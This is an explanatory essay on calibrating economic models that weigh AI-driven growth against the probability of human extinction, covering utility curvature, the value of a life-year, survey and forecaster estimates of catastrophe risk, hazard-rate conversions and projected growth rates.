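# Calibrating economic models of AI growth and catastrophe risk, and how fragile their conclusions are

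## What the models decide and which numbers they need

A growth-risk model is an economic model that weighs the gains from advanced AI against the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. The gains are usually faster growth in consumption, and sometimes longer lives. The catastrophe is usually human extinction, though some economists include other losses that are as complete and permanent. These models draw on growth theory and on decades of research on how much a society should give up to prevent deaths. Their recommendations range from developing AI quickly to not building it at all.

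The maximum acceptable risks in these papers differ surprisingly widely, given how much of the mathematics is the same. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, compared a world with AI to a world without it. In one central case, he found that society should accept up to a 4.9% chance of killing everyone in return for growth of 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner made the same comparison with the same family of utility functions in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). For the same growth and risk aversion, they found a maximum acceptable risk of under 0.001%, which in practice means not building AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an inequality of the same form but counted the remaining life-years of people now alive, and arrived at a maximum of 97%.

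Bostrom differs from the economists in what he counts, and he assumes that superintelligence would end ageing. Jones's results differ from Growiec and Prettner's almost entirely because they value a year of life differently. Jones uses US data to set the value at six times a person's yearly consumption. Growiec and Prettner's results imply a multiple in the tens of thousands because of how they scale consumption. Checking only the equations would miss this difference, so the inputs deserve at least as much attention.

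### The parts the models share

Most of these models have a *planner*, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses whatever gives society the highest expected welfare. To calculate expected welfare, the planner multiplies the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, if extinction counts as zero, a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of extinction give an expected welfare of 90.

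Welfare in a given year depends on *utility*, a number that stands for how good a level of consumption is for the person who has it. Most economists in this field use constant-relative-risk-aversion utility, which Jones writes as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is consumption and γ is the *curvature*, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1 the formula turns into a logarithm. At γ = 2 it is simply ū − 1/c, and the effect of curvature is easy to see. Going from a consumption of 1 to 2 adds half a unit of utility. Going from 2 to 4 adds a quarter. Even infinite consumption would add only one unit to what a person has at c = 1.

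The constant ū determines how good it is to be alive at all, compared with being a little richer. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Without ū, the formula would give every living person negative utility when γ is above 1, so death would count as better than life.

The planner also *discounts* future welfare, giving it less weight the further off it is. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a constant stream of utility is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly amount. Population growth lowers the effective discount rate, because more people will be alive to enjoy the future, and mortality raises it.

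Every letter in these formulas needs a value before the model can produce a number. *Calibration* means choosing those values from data, surveys, other studies or judgement.

### Whether, when and how much

Economists have put at least three different decisions to models of this sort, and the answers come in different units.

One decision is whether to build the technology at all. This depends on the *risk cutoff*, the probability of catastrophe at which the planner is indifferent between using AI and going without it. The three results above are all risk cutoffs.

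Another decision is when to build AI, or how fast. A planner who would refuse AI today might accept it in ten years if safety research had made it less dangerous. Bostrom turns to this question after his cutoff, and for most of the starting risks he tries, the best delay is a single-digit number of years or none. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found that adoption should be gradual while society learns about the dangers, though they model social damages in general, not extinction in particular. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that stagnation is itself dangerous once any risky technology exists. In their model, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

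The newest work on timing examines rules for pacing AI companies. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a limit on delay when nobody knows how productive safety research is. He defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He reports this risk and customers' lost services separately, without converting one into the other, so his model yields no cutoff.

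The remaining decision is how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will arrive and looks for the share of national income that should go to making it safer, which is at least 1% a year in most of the cases he tries. He calls this question complementary to his earlier one, and the value of life affects both answers. A higher value lowers the risk the planner will accept in exchange for growth and raises the amount worth spending on safety. Someone can therefore believe both that AI is worth building at a 1% risk and that society spends far too little on reducing that risk.

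### Jones's build-or-forgo model

The cutoff is the simplest of these answers to compute, and Jones's version is a good one to take apart.

Society makes one choice, once. It adopts AI for good or forgoes it for good. Adoption carries a one-time risk, δ, which resolves on the spot: with probability δ every human dies, and otherwise everyone goes on to enjoy faster growth for ever. Write U(with) for welfare with AI if nothing goes wrong, and U(without) for welfare if society forgoes it. Since extinction counts as zero, the planner should use AI if

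(1 − δ) × U(with) > U(without)

Setting the two sides equal and solving for δ gives the cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(without) / U(with)

Bostrom's figure comes from the same calculation. He assumes an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, and 1 − 40/1,400 is about 97%.

Jones's central case uses six numbers. The curvature of utility is 2, and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. Mortality is 1% a year with or without AI, and time preference net of births is another 1%, so the planner discounts at 2% a year.

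The constant ū is set from the value of a life-year, v. This is the utility of living through a year divided by the utility of a proportional rise in consumption, or u(c)/(u′(c)·c). With today's consumption set to 1 and γ = 2, v equals ū − 1, so ū must be 7 for v to equal 6.

Utility in any year is then 7 − 1/c. The 7 never changes, and at a discount rate of 2% the whole stream of sevens is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The 1/c is what people lose by not being infinitely rich. It shrinks as consumption grows, so its total is 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the growth rate. That gives:

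- without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
- with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- cutoff: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

Growth five times as fast adds little to welfare because most welfare comes from consumption at today's level. If consumption stayed at that level for ever, welfare would be 300. Ordinary growth of 2% adds 25, and AI adds a further 16.7. A planner who builds AI risks losing 325 to gain 16.7, and so builds only if the chance of catastrophe is small. The cutoff is very different under other settings (Jones gets 35% with curvature close to 1, and 29% if AI also halves mortality).

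The 4.9% comes from the November 2023 working paper. The model seems to have changed before the article was published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In a summary for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) describes a version with separate rates for how people discount their own future and how the planner discounts future generations. In his August 2025 slides, Jones puts the cutoff for a curvature of 2 or 3 at "2% or less". The example from here on uses the 2023 version, which anyone can redo on a pocket calculator.

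The model leaves out much of the real problem, including any risk of extinction without AI, the option to spend on safety, and the option to wait. Jones lists the last two among his omissions. He adds that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would set a lower cutoff.

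### Where the six numbers come from

| Input | Value | Basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | US growth over the past 150 years | Measured, then projected forward |
| Mortality | 1% a year | Round figure, implying a life expectancy of 100 years | Assumed, loosely tied to data |
| Value of a life-year (v) | 6 years of consumption | Value of a statistical life of about $10 million | Elicited from people, then converted |
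| Curvature (γ) | 2 | A standard value in macroeconomics | Assumed, within a range of estimates |
| Time preference net of births | 1% a year | Jones's choice | Assumed |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Jones's choice | Assumed |

Of the model's inputs, only economic growth without AI can be measured in the ordinary sense. Even then, the data cover the last 150 years, while the model requires growth figures for the next few centuries.

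The value of a life-year takes more steps to derive. US agencies that write safety rules value a life at around $10 million, based on what people will give up to avoid small risks of death. Jones spreads this over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides by consumption per person of about $40,000. A year of life is then worth a little over 6 times annual consumption per person. His later paper on safety spending puts consumption at $56,000, which would lower the ratio to about 4.5. Neither ratio is a mistake, but an input that looks like data can change by more than a quarter when an economist updates one part of it. The input also describes how Americans treat small risks to themselves, which may be a poor guide to how anyone should treat a risk to everybody.

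There is similar doubt about curvature. Growiec and Prettner cite empirical studies to support a range from 0.7 to 2, but those estimates are for individuals. They concede that nobody knows whether a person's wish to smooth consumption over time has much to do with prudence about extinction, and they call the whole area "uncharted territory".

Jones sets growth with AI at 10% a year, a rate no frontier economy has ever sustained. He says he chose such a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Growiec and Prettner vary the same input from 5% to 40%.

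The table deliberately omits the probability of catastrophe. Jones did need a risk rate for a simpler model earlier in the working paper, where the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that might end the world in any one of them. He tried 1% and 2% a year and wrote that these values are "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years at 1%, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, but never switches it on at 2%. Solving for a cutoff avoids having to invent a risk rate, but making a recommendation still requires an actual probability to compare with the cutoff.

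Jones writes that the models are meant to bring out the economic forces at work, not to give an exact answer, because the answer depends on parameters that nobody can quantify precisely. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he cautioned that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

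The warning is fair because the planner's decision depends on which estimate of existential risk is used. The available estimates are elicited from people. Jones's paper on safety spending cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Jones's own baseline is 1%, which he regards as conservative. At 1%, expected welfare with AI is 0.99 × 341.7, or 338.3, comfortably above the 325 that society gets without it, so the planner builds AI. At 10%, expected welfare is 307.5, and the planner refuses. At 5%, it is 324.6, and the planner still refuses, but the difference is only about 0.1%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the six inputs.

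## Turning a forecaster's probability of catastrophe into a model's risk rate

A forecaster who gives AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity usually has a period in mind, such as the years to 2100. Growth-risk models need this probability in another form, either as a one-time risk, as in Jones's build-or-forgo model, or as a risk per year, as in models where society can stop partway. The conversion takes one line of algebra, but it can change a model's conclusion from stopping AI immediately to running it for more than a century.

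### From a probability to a yearly rate

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe within T years at p. An economist can treat p as a one-time risk, δ, which amounts to assuming that the danger comes with a single decision and ends once humanity has survived it. The alternative is a *hazard rate*, h, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time. Their running total is the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the chance of surviving is e^(−H), so

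p = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is the same every year, H is h × T, and rearranging gives

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

A 10% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.9), or 0.105. The hazard rate is then 2.1% a year if the forecaster meant the next 5 years, 0.53% for the next 20 and about 0.1% for a century. For small probabilities, dividing the probability by the number of years gives nearly the same answers, but for high ones it gives a rate that is too low. A 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39 and a rate of 92% a year, whereas simple division gives 50%. A hazard rate can exceed 100% a year because it is not a probability.

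### Estimates from AI researchers

Jones takes his 5% or 10% from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of the people they contacted. The survey ran in October 2023. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

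| Cause and horizon in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These medians are a little odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from AI advances overall, yet its median is higher. Adding a 100-year limit doesn't change the median. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap between 5% and 10% probably comes more from how the questions were worded than from what respondents believe.

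In another question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among five outcomes. They gave "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of only 9%. One would expect a higher mean here, because the question assumes the technology will arrive and the category is broader.

The word "disempowerment" is also a problem for a model that scores catastrophe as zero, because people could lose control and still survive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, says that nobody knows how much of the 5% stands for extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. The difference can change the model's recommendation. In Jones's central case, a 5% chance of extinction is just enough to make the planner refuse AI. Suppose that half of the 5% instead stands for a future in which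 people lose control but go on living at today's standard, which the same model values at 300. Expected welfare with AI then rises to about 332, compared with 325 without it, so the planner builds it. Someone who thinks life under the control of machines is worth much less than 300 would reject this valuation.

Then there is the choice between median and mean. The means are two to three times the medians or more, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. In the build-or-forgo model, expected welfare falls in a straight line as δ rises, so a planner who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean. At 16.2%, expected welfare is 286 and the planner refuses by a wide margin. The case for the median is that a few careless or extreme answers cannot move it much. (With hazard rates, even the mean is the wrong summary, because welfare no longer falls in a straight line.)

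Most of the people whom AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Grace has decent evidence against this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, and respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median. This evidence supports the median more than the mean, which a modest surplus of very worried respondents could still raise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much self-selection can matter. It reports that the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard, when asked nearly the same question, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%.

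AI researchers are also not specialists in catastrophic AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when the FAQ appeared.

### Estimates from forecasters

People who are good at forecasting give much lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 88 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on questions about the nearer future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the results with their own in the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper. The superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.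 The planner in Jones's model would choose to build AI at either level of risk.

A good track record is a reason to trust a forecaster, but no one has a track record on extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers hope to learn from questions that resolve in 2030 whether forecasters who are accurate over five to eight years differ from others in their views on long-run risks. Growiec and Prettner cite Metaculus, a prediction platform whose users in March 2026 put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. They repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival would not be alive to be penalised.

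More discussion seems unlikely to close the gap soon. The Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. In the median pair, the two sides differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100. The forecasters then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change someone's mind. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the expected effect of one of the best questions at about 1.2 percentage points.

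The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from a newer panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress to 2030 is slow and leaves AI as a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the median expert put it at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These are catastrophe risks and are easy to mistake for extinction risks, which may be much lower. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for a catastrophe on this scale was four times their median for extinction.

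The usual gap between experts and forecasters reverses for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster on the panel saw a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, against 62% for the median expert. Superforecasters therefore seem to think a serious accident is likely but doubt that it would lead to everyone's death.

The high-end estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026), has called for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Gan builds his scenario on the Project's worked example, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed "takeoff". The takeoff runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the Project expects it to last 18 months. The 75%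 figure is a small group's judgement about one course of events. The Project lowers it to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk.

News reports also give probabilities for much milder events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts. Those experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000, so an economist who entered this 20% as δ would be using the probability of a much milder event than the one δ represents.

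Applying the constant-rate formula to each source gives the last column here:

| Who | Event | Horizon | Probability | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.05% |
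| Experts on the 2026 panel, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of people | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Experts in the MIT study | Weapons capabilities or harm that could kill millions | 5 years | 20% | 4.5% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible loss of control | 18 months | 75% | 92% |

The largest hazard is nearly 19,000 times the smallest. The probabilities differ by a factor of about 200, and the rest of the gap comes from their different time horizons.

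### What a constant rate leaves out

Growiec and Prettner point out that even a small constant hazard h makes extinction certain eventually, with an expected wait of 1/h years. Two of the three AI Impacts questions have no time limit, so a respondent who answered 5% to either cannot have had a constant hazard in mind. That answer makes sense only if the danger fades, perhaps because people learn to control AI or because the critical moment passes. The 2026 panel's medians for rapid progress also suggest that the hazard falls, from about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 to half that afterwards.

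The rate can vary just as much inside the horizon. The AI Futures Project's 75% comes to 7.7% a month if spread evenly. Gan's scenario counts both the danger of operating a model and the danger of moving to a stronger one. Its hazard starts at 0.47% a month and ends at 120%, with three quarters of the total falling in the last three months. A government that halted development after 15 months would have run a risk of nearly 70% under the constant rate, but about 29% under Gan's. Gan assumed this shape rather than measuring it, though it fits the common view that more capable systems are more dangerous.

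The last difficulty is that a forecaster's number usually includes the chance that advanced AI never arrives. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom), the popular name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that an AI with good initial goals later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. Setting all four to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%. Setting p₁ to 100%, p₂ and p₃ to 30%, and p₄ to 50% gives almost the same result.

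A planner deciding whether to build AI needs the risk *given* that it arrives, which is p(doom)/p₁, or about 37% in the first case and about 20% in the second. Jones assumes that AI is certain to bring 10% growth once society adopts it, so pairing that growth with an unadjusted p(doom) discounts the danger, but not the benefit, for the chance that AI doesn't arrive. The correction can matter even at modest risks. The tournament's AI experts gave 3% by 2100. If they thought AI powerful enough to be dangerous had less than a 61% chance of arriving by then, their risk given arrival was above Jones's 4.9% cutoff. This adjustment had probably shrunk by 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050.

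### Jones's model of how long to run AI

In the simplest model of Jones's 2023 paper, society chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard rate h (δ in his notation). He simplifies the algebra by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), and everyone then consumes c = c₀e^(gT) for ever. T is therefore closer to an amount of AI use than to a length of calendar time.

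The planner chooses T to make e^(−hT) × u(c) as large as possible. One more year brings a probability h of losing everything, which costs h × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × u′(c) × c. The planner stops when the cost has caught up with the gain. Setting the two equal and dividing by h × u′(c) × c gives

v(c) = g/h

where v(c) is the value of a life-year, u(c)/(u′(c)c). Population and the discount rate drop out because they scale both sides equally. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and eventually more growth is not worth the danger.

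This rule explains why Jones's planner runs the AI for 40 years at a hazard of 1% but never starts it at 2%. With logarithmic utility and today's consumption set to 1, the value of a life-year, v(c), is 6 + ln c. Growth is again 10%. At a 1% hazard, g/h is 10, so the planner stops when ln c reaches 4, which takes 40 years. Consumption is then about 55 times today's level, whereas US income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. At a 2% hazard, g/h is 5, and the planner never starts because a life-year is already worth 6. Jones thinks the plausible range of hazards surely includes both 1% and 2%.

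For logarithmic utility the rule reduces to a formula that is easier to play with:

T = 1/h − v/g

Here v is today's value of a life-year, so v/g is 60 years. The planner runs the AI for 60 years less than the expected wait for catastrophe. That is 40 years (100 − 60) at a hazard of 1%, under 7 years at 1.5%, and zero above 1.67%. Jones's reversal is therefore steep but continuous. The 1.67% limit is the same at any curvature, because it depends only on today's v. Curvature does change how long the planner continues when the hazard is below the limit. At a hazard of 1%, Jones gets 4.5 years with γ = 2 and 2.4 years with γ = 3, at total risks of 4% and 2%.

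Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, and utility is still logarithmic. If the 10% refers to the next 5 years, the hazard is 2.1% a year and the planner stops the AI at once. If it refers to the next 20 years, the hazard is 0.53% a year and the planner runs the AI for 190 − 60 = 130 years, with a total extinction risk close to 50%. That total assumes the same hazard continues through years 21 to 130, which the forecast did not cover.

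Lower hazards make this worse. The planner's cumulative hazard, h × T, equals 1 − 60h, so as h falls towards zero, it rises towards 1 and the accepted risk of extinction rises towards 63%. In his paper on safety spending, Jones uses a baseline of 1% for a one-time risk over about a decade. If that is converted to 0.1% a year and put into his earlier model, the planner runs AI for about 935 years, at a total risk of 61%. Jones never uses this figure in the earlier model, and the result is a good reason not to.

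The choice of horizon can determine whether a forecast implies a hazard above 1.67%. The forecaster's probability has to exceed only 8% if the horizon is five years, but 81% if it is a century. Of the six estimates in the table of hazards, only the two with horizons of five years or less imply a hazard above 1.67%, and neither is strictly about extinction.

Suppose instead that the danger ends when the forecast does. The result in the five-year case then reverses. Running the AI for five years and stopping gives 0.9 × 6.5, or 5.85, which is less than the 6 the planner already has. But running it for seven years gives 0.9 × 6.7, or 6.03, and every further year is free of risk, so the planner starts the AI and never stops it. The same 10% forecast has now led the planner to refuse in one case, to run the AI for 130 years at even odds of extinction in another, and to run it forever at a 10%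 risk in a third.

Raising curvature to γ = 2 reduces some of this problem. In the 20-year case, the planner then runs the AI for about 10 years at a total risk near 5%, which is within the period the forecaster had in mind. The modeler still has to specify what happens after the forecast horizon. If the danger comes from a single transition, it is safer to skip the conversion and use the probability as a one-time risk, adjusted for the chance that AI never arrives.

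### Whether such guesses are worth using

Some critics say that even AI experts have no valid basis for predictions like these, and there is plenty of evidence to support them. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of p(doom) that run from zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write about AI risk. The wording of the question can affect the estimate even more than the choice of expert. An online post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an experiment that the Institute published in 2023. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. When they were asked for odds of "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times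 smaller.

Those respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers, and AI Impacts doubts that the effect carries over. Grace points out that someone who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, hardly 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably dealt with other small probabilities, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This is fair evidence that researchers who write 5% mean something like 5%, but not that their estimate is right.

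Grace also replies that guessing is unavoidable, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how harmful it will be. This holds in the build-or-forgo model, where a planner who leaves out catastrophe sets δ to zero, and one who refuses to build until someone produces a respectable probability acts as if δ were above 4.9%. Some number is therefore always in use, but it doesn't follow that the number should be a survey median.

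How much precision a planner needs depends on the model's cutoff. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is hundreds of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's cutoff, so their planner refuses on any estimate in the table, and only something like the 1-in-15-million answer would change the decision. Bostrom's 97% cutoff is above every estimate in the table, including the AI Futures Project's. Someone who accepts either model can therefore ignore most of the disagreement over forecasts. The tournament's forecasters are below Jones's 4.9% cutoff and the median AI researcher is almost exactly at it, so under his model the decision depends on a difference of a few percentage points, which a change in the question's wording could produce.

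## How large the benefits of AI are and when they arrive

Jones's 4.9% cutoff assumes that, in return for the risk, the planner gets consumption growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, starting immediately and lasting forever. If AI brings less growth, or brings it later, the planner should accept less risk. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5%, which is now almost exactly at the cutoff, would then be well above it.

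Economists use "faster growth" loosely to mean several different things. A permanent rise in the growth rate puts consumption further ahead of its old path every year. After a temporary rise, growth returns to its old rate, but people stay richer than they would have been. A one-off rise in the level of output occurs if, for example, a tool makes everyone 1% more productive and has no further effect. In Jones's paper, a *singularity* means infinite consumption from the day AI arrives.

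Only the path of consumption varies in the table; the other inputs are Jones's. The singularity figures and the 4.9% are also his, and the rest are calculated with his formula.

| What AI does to consumption | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, log utility |
|---|---|---|
| One-off rise of 1% | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| One-off doubling | 3.7% | 9% |
| 3% growth for ever | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% growth for ever | 3.2% | 18% |
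| 10% growth for ever | 4.9% | 36% |
| 10% growth for ten years, then 2% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| 10% growth for ever, starting in ten years | 3.3% | 32% |
| 30% growth for ever | 6.3% | 67% |
| Immediate singularity | 7.1% | 100% |

With a curvature of 2, utility has a ceiling, so further increases in growth matter less when growth is already high. Going from 3% to 10% growth more than triples the cutoff, while going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises it by less than 50%. Ten years of 10% growth leave people 2.2 times as rich as they would otherwise be, and that alone brings 70% of the gain from permanent 10% growth. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so for a planner who uses it, knowing whether AI will bring growth of 3% or 30% is very important.

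With a curvature of 2, each year of delay before the faster growth begins shrinks the gain by about 4%. Half of this comes from discounting and half from ordinary growth, which makes people richer in the meantime, so extra consumption benefits them less. A ten-year delay cuts the gain from 16.7 to 11.2, and a twenty-year delay lowers the cutoff to 2.3%. These figures assume that society takes the risk today and gets the faster growth later. If the danger and the growth both arrive in ten years, the cutoff is 4.0%.

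Delays of this length are plausible. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts of when AI will outperform people at all economically valuable work, and these range from 2027 to 2047. Firms would then need time to reorganise around it.

### From GDP to consumption

Forecasters usually predict GDP, but the planner cares about consumption per person. The two grow at different rates partly because the population grows. If GDP grows by 3.5% a year and the population by 0.5%, GDP per person grows by only about 3%.

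Another part is investment, because GDP includes spending on data centres, which isn't consumption. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the US buildout will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Household spending is roughly two-thirds of US GDP, so if all of this money came out of household spending, consumption would be about 5% lower for eight years. In Jones's central case, this lowers the cutoff only from 4.9% to 4.8%.

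The benefits of AI are smaller if fast growth requires heavy saving from the start. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an economy run by AI grows faster the more of its output it saves. But their welfare comparison starts consumption at today's level with or without AI, so it leaves out the consumption given up to get the extra growth. If reaching 10% growth meant halving consumption at the outset, Jones's cutoff would drop to 2.5%. It would also drop to 2.5% if only half the population received the faster growth and everyone else stayed on the 2% path. An average growth rate doesn't show whether consumption falls at the outset or how many people receive the faster growth.

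### Where the growth rates come from

Jones also explains what his deliberately generous 10% growth rate would require. In the growth models he has in mind, new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Steady growth then requires an ever larger research workforce, and the long-run growth rate is proportional to how fast that workforce grows. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would mean expanding the number of researchers at least five times as fast as today. Human populations can't grow that fast, but software that does research might, since anyone with enough computers can copy it. The 10% figure therefore depends on AI being able to stand in for researchers.

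Growiec and Prettner expect faster growth, 20–30% a year, because that is how fast computing power has historically grown under Moore's Law. Production today needs human thinking, which firms can't accumulate the way they accumulate machines. Once AI supplies the thinking, firms can build more of every input, and output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots.

This result depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between machines and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is 1 or less, accumulating machines cannot sustain growth, because each new machine has less human labour to work with. Accumulation can sustain growth by itself only if the elasticity exceeds a threshold somewhere above 1. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI moves the economy past this threshold and that energy and other hardware keep up. They acknowledge that power supply, cooling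 and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow progress, and that new energy sources or quantum computing could speed it up.

In their own results, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how fast the economy grows with AI. At a discount rate of 3%, raising that growth from 5% to 40% lifts the acceptable risk from 9% to 53% under log utility. With a curvature of 2, the same change lifts it only from about 0.0005% to 0.0012%, and the planner refuses AI at either growth rate.

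Many economists doubt that AI will automate everything, and in their models the remaining tasks limit total output. In an economy split evenly between two groups of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one half between them, output doubles if AI does one group in unlimited quantities at no cost. If all the displaced workers move to the other group, output quadruples, and after that it grows only as fast as the remaining human work improves. This is far less than permanent growth of 30%, but in Jones's central case an immediate quadrupling would justify a risk of up to 5.5%, more than permanent growth of 10% would. That speed is unrealistic, however, and a doubling spread over twenty years would justify a risk of up to 2.7%.

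Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines several of these mechanisms in a model called GATE. Spending on computing makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates a larger share of tasks, and automation raises the output that pays for further computing. The growth rate is calculated within the model instead of assumed, which is an improvement. But modellers still have to estimate how much computing it takes to automate each task, and for tasks that AI cannot yet do, these estimates are largely guesswork.

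The lowest estimates come from adding up savings on individual tasks. For example, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management work, in which each year of progress in frontier models cut task times by 8%. It projects this forward to an average productivity gain of 175% on the tasks AI can help with. Those tasks make up 19.9% of the total, and labour accounts for 57% of their costs. Multiplying the three numbers gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

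Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, uses a similar approach but reaches a far lower figure. According to *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025), he expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that produce it) by less than 0.53% over a decade. If consumption rises in step with productivity, his figure gives a cutoff of about 0.03% in Jones's central case, compared with about 1.1% for the 20% figure. With a cutoff of 0.03%, the planner would refuse even the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction.

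That comparison is unreliable, though, because Acemoglu's estimate is for AI as a modest tool, which may not be able to kill everyone. *Scaling Laws* also holds the mix of tasks in the economy fixed and leaves out faster research. Growiec and Prettner argue that adding up gains task by task no longer works once AI does research itself or surpasses people at all cognitive work. The catastrophe forecasts are mainly about AI of that sort, so task-based estimates are a poor guide to the benefits the planner should weigh against the risk.

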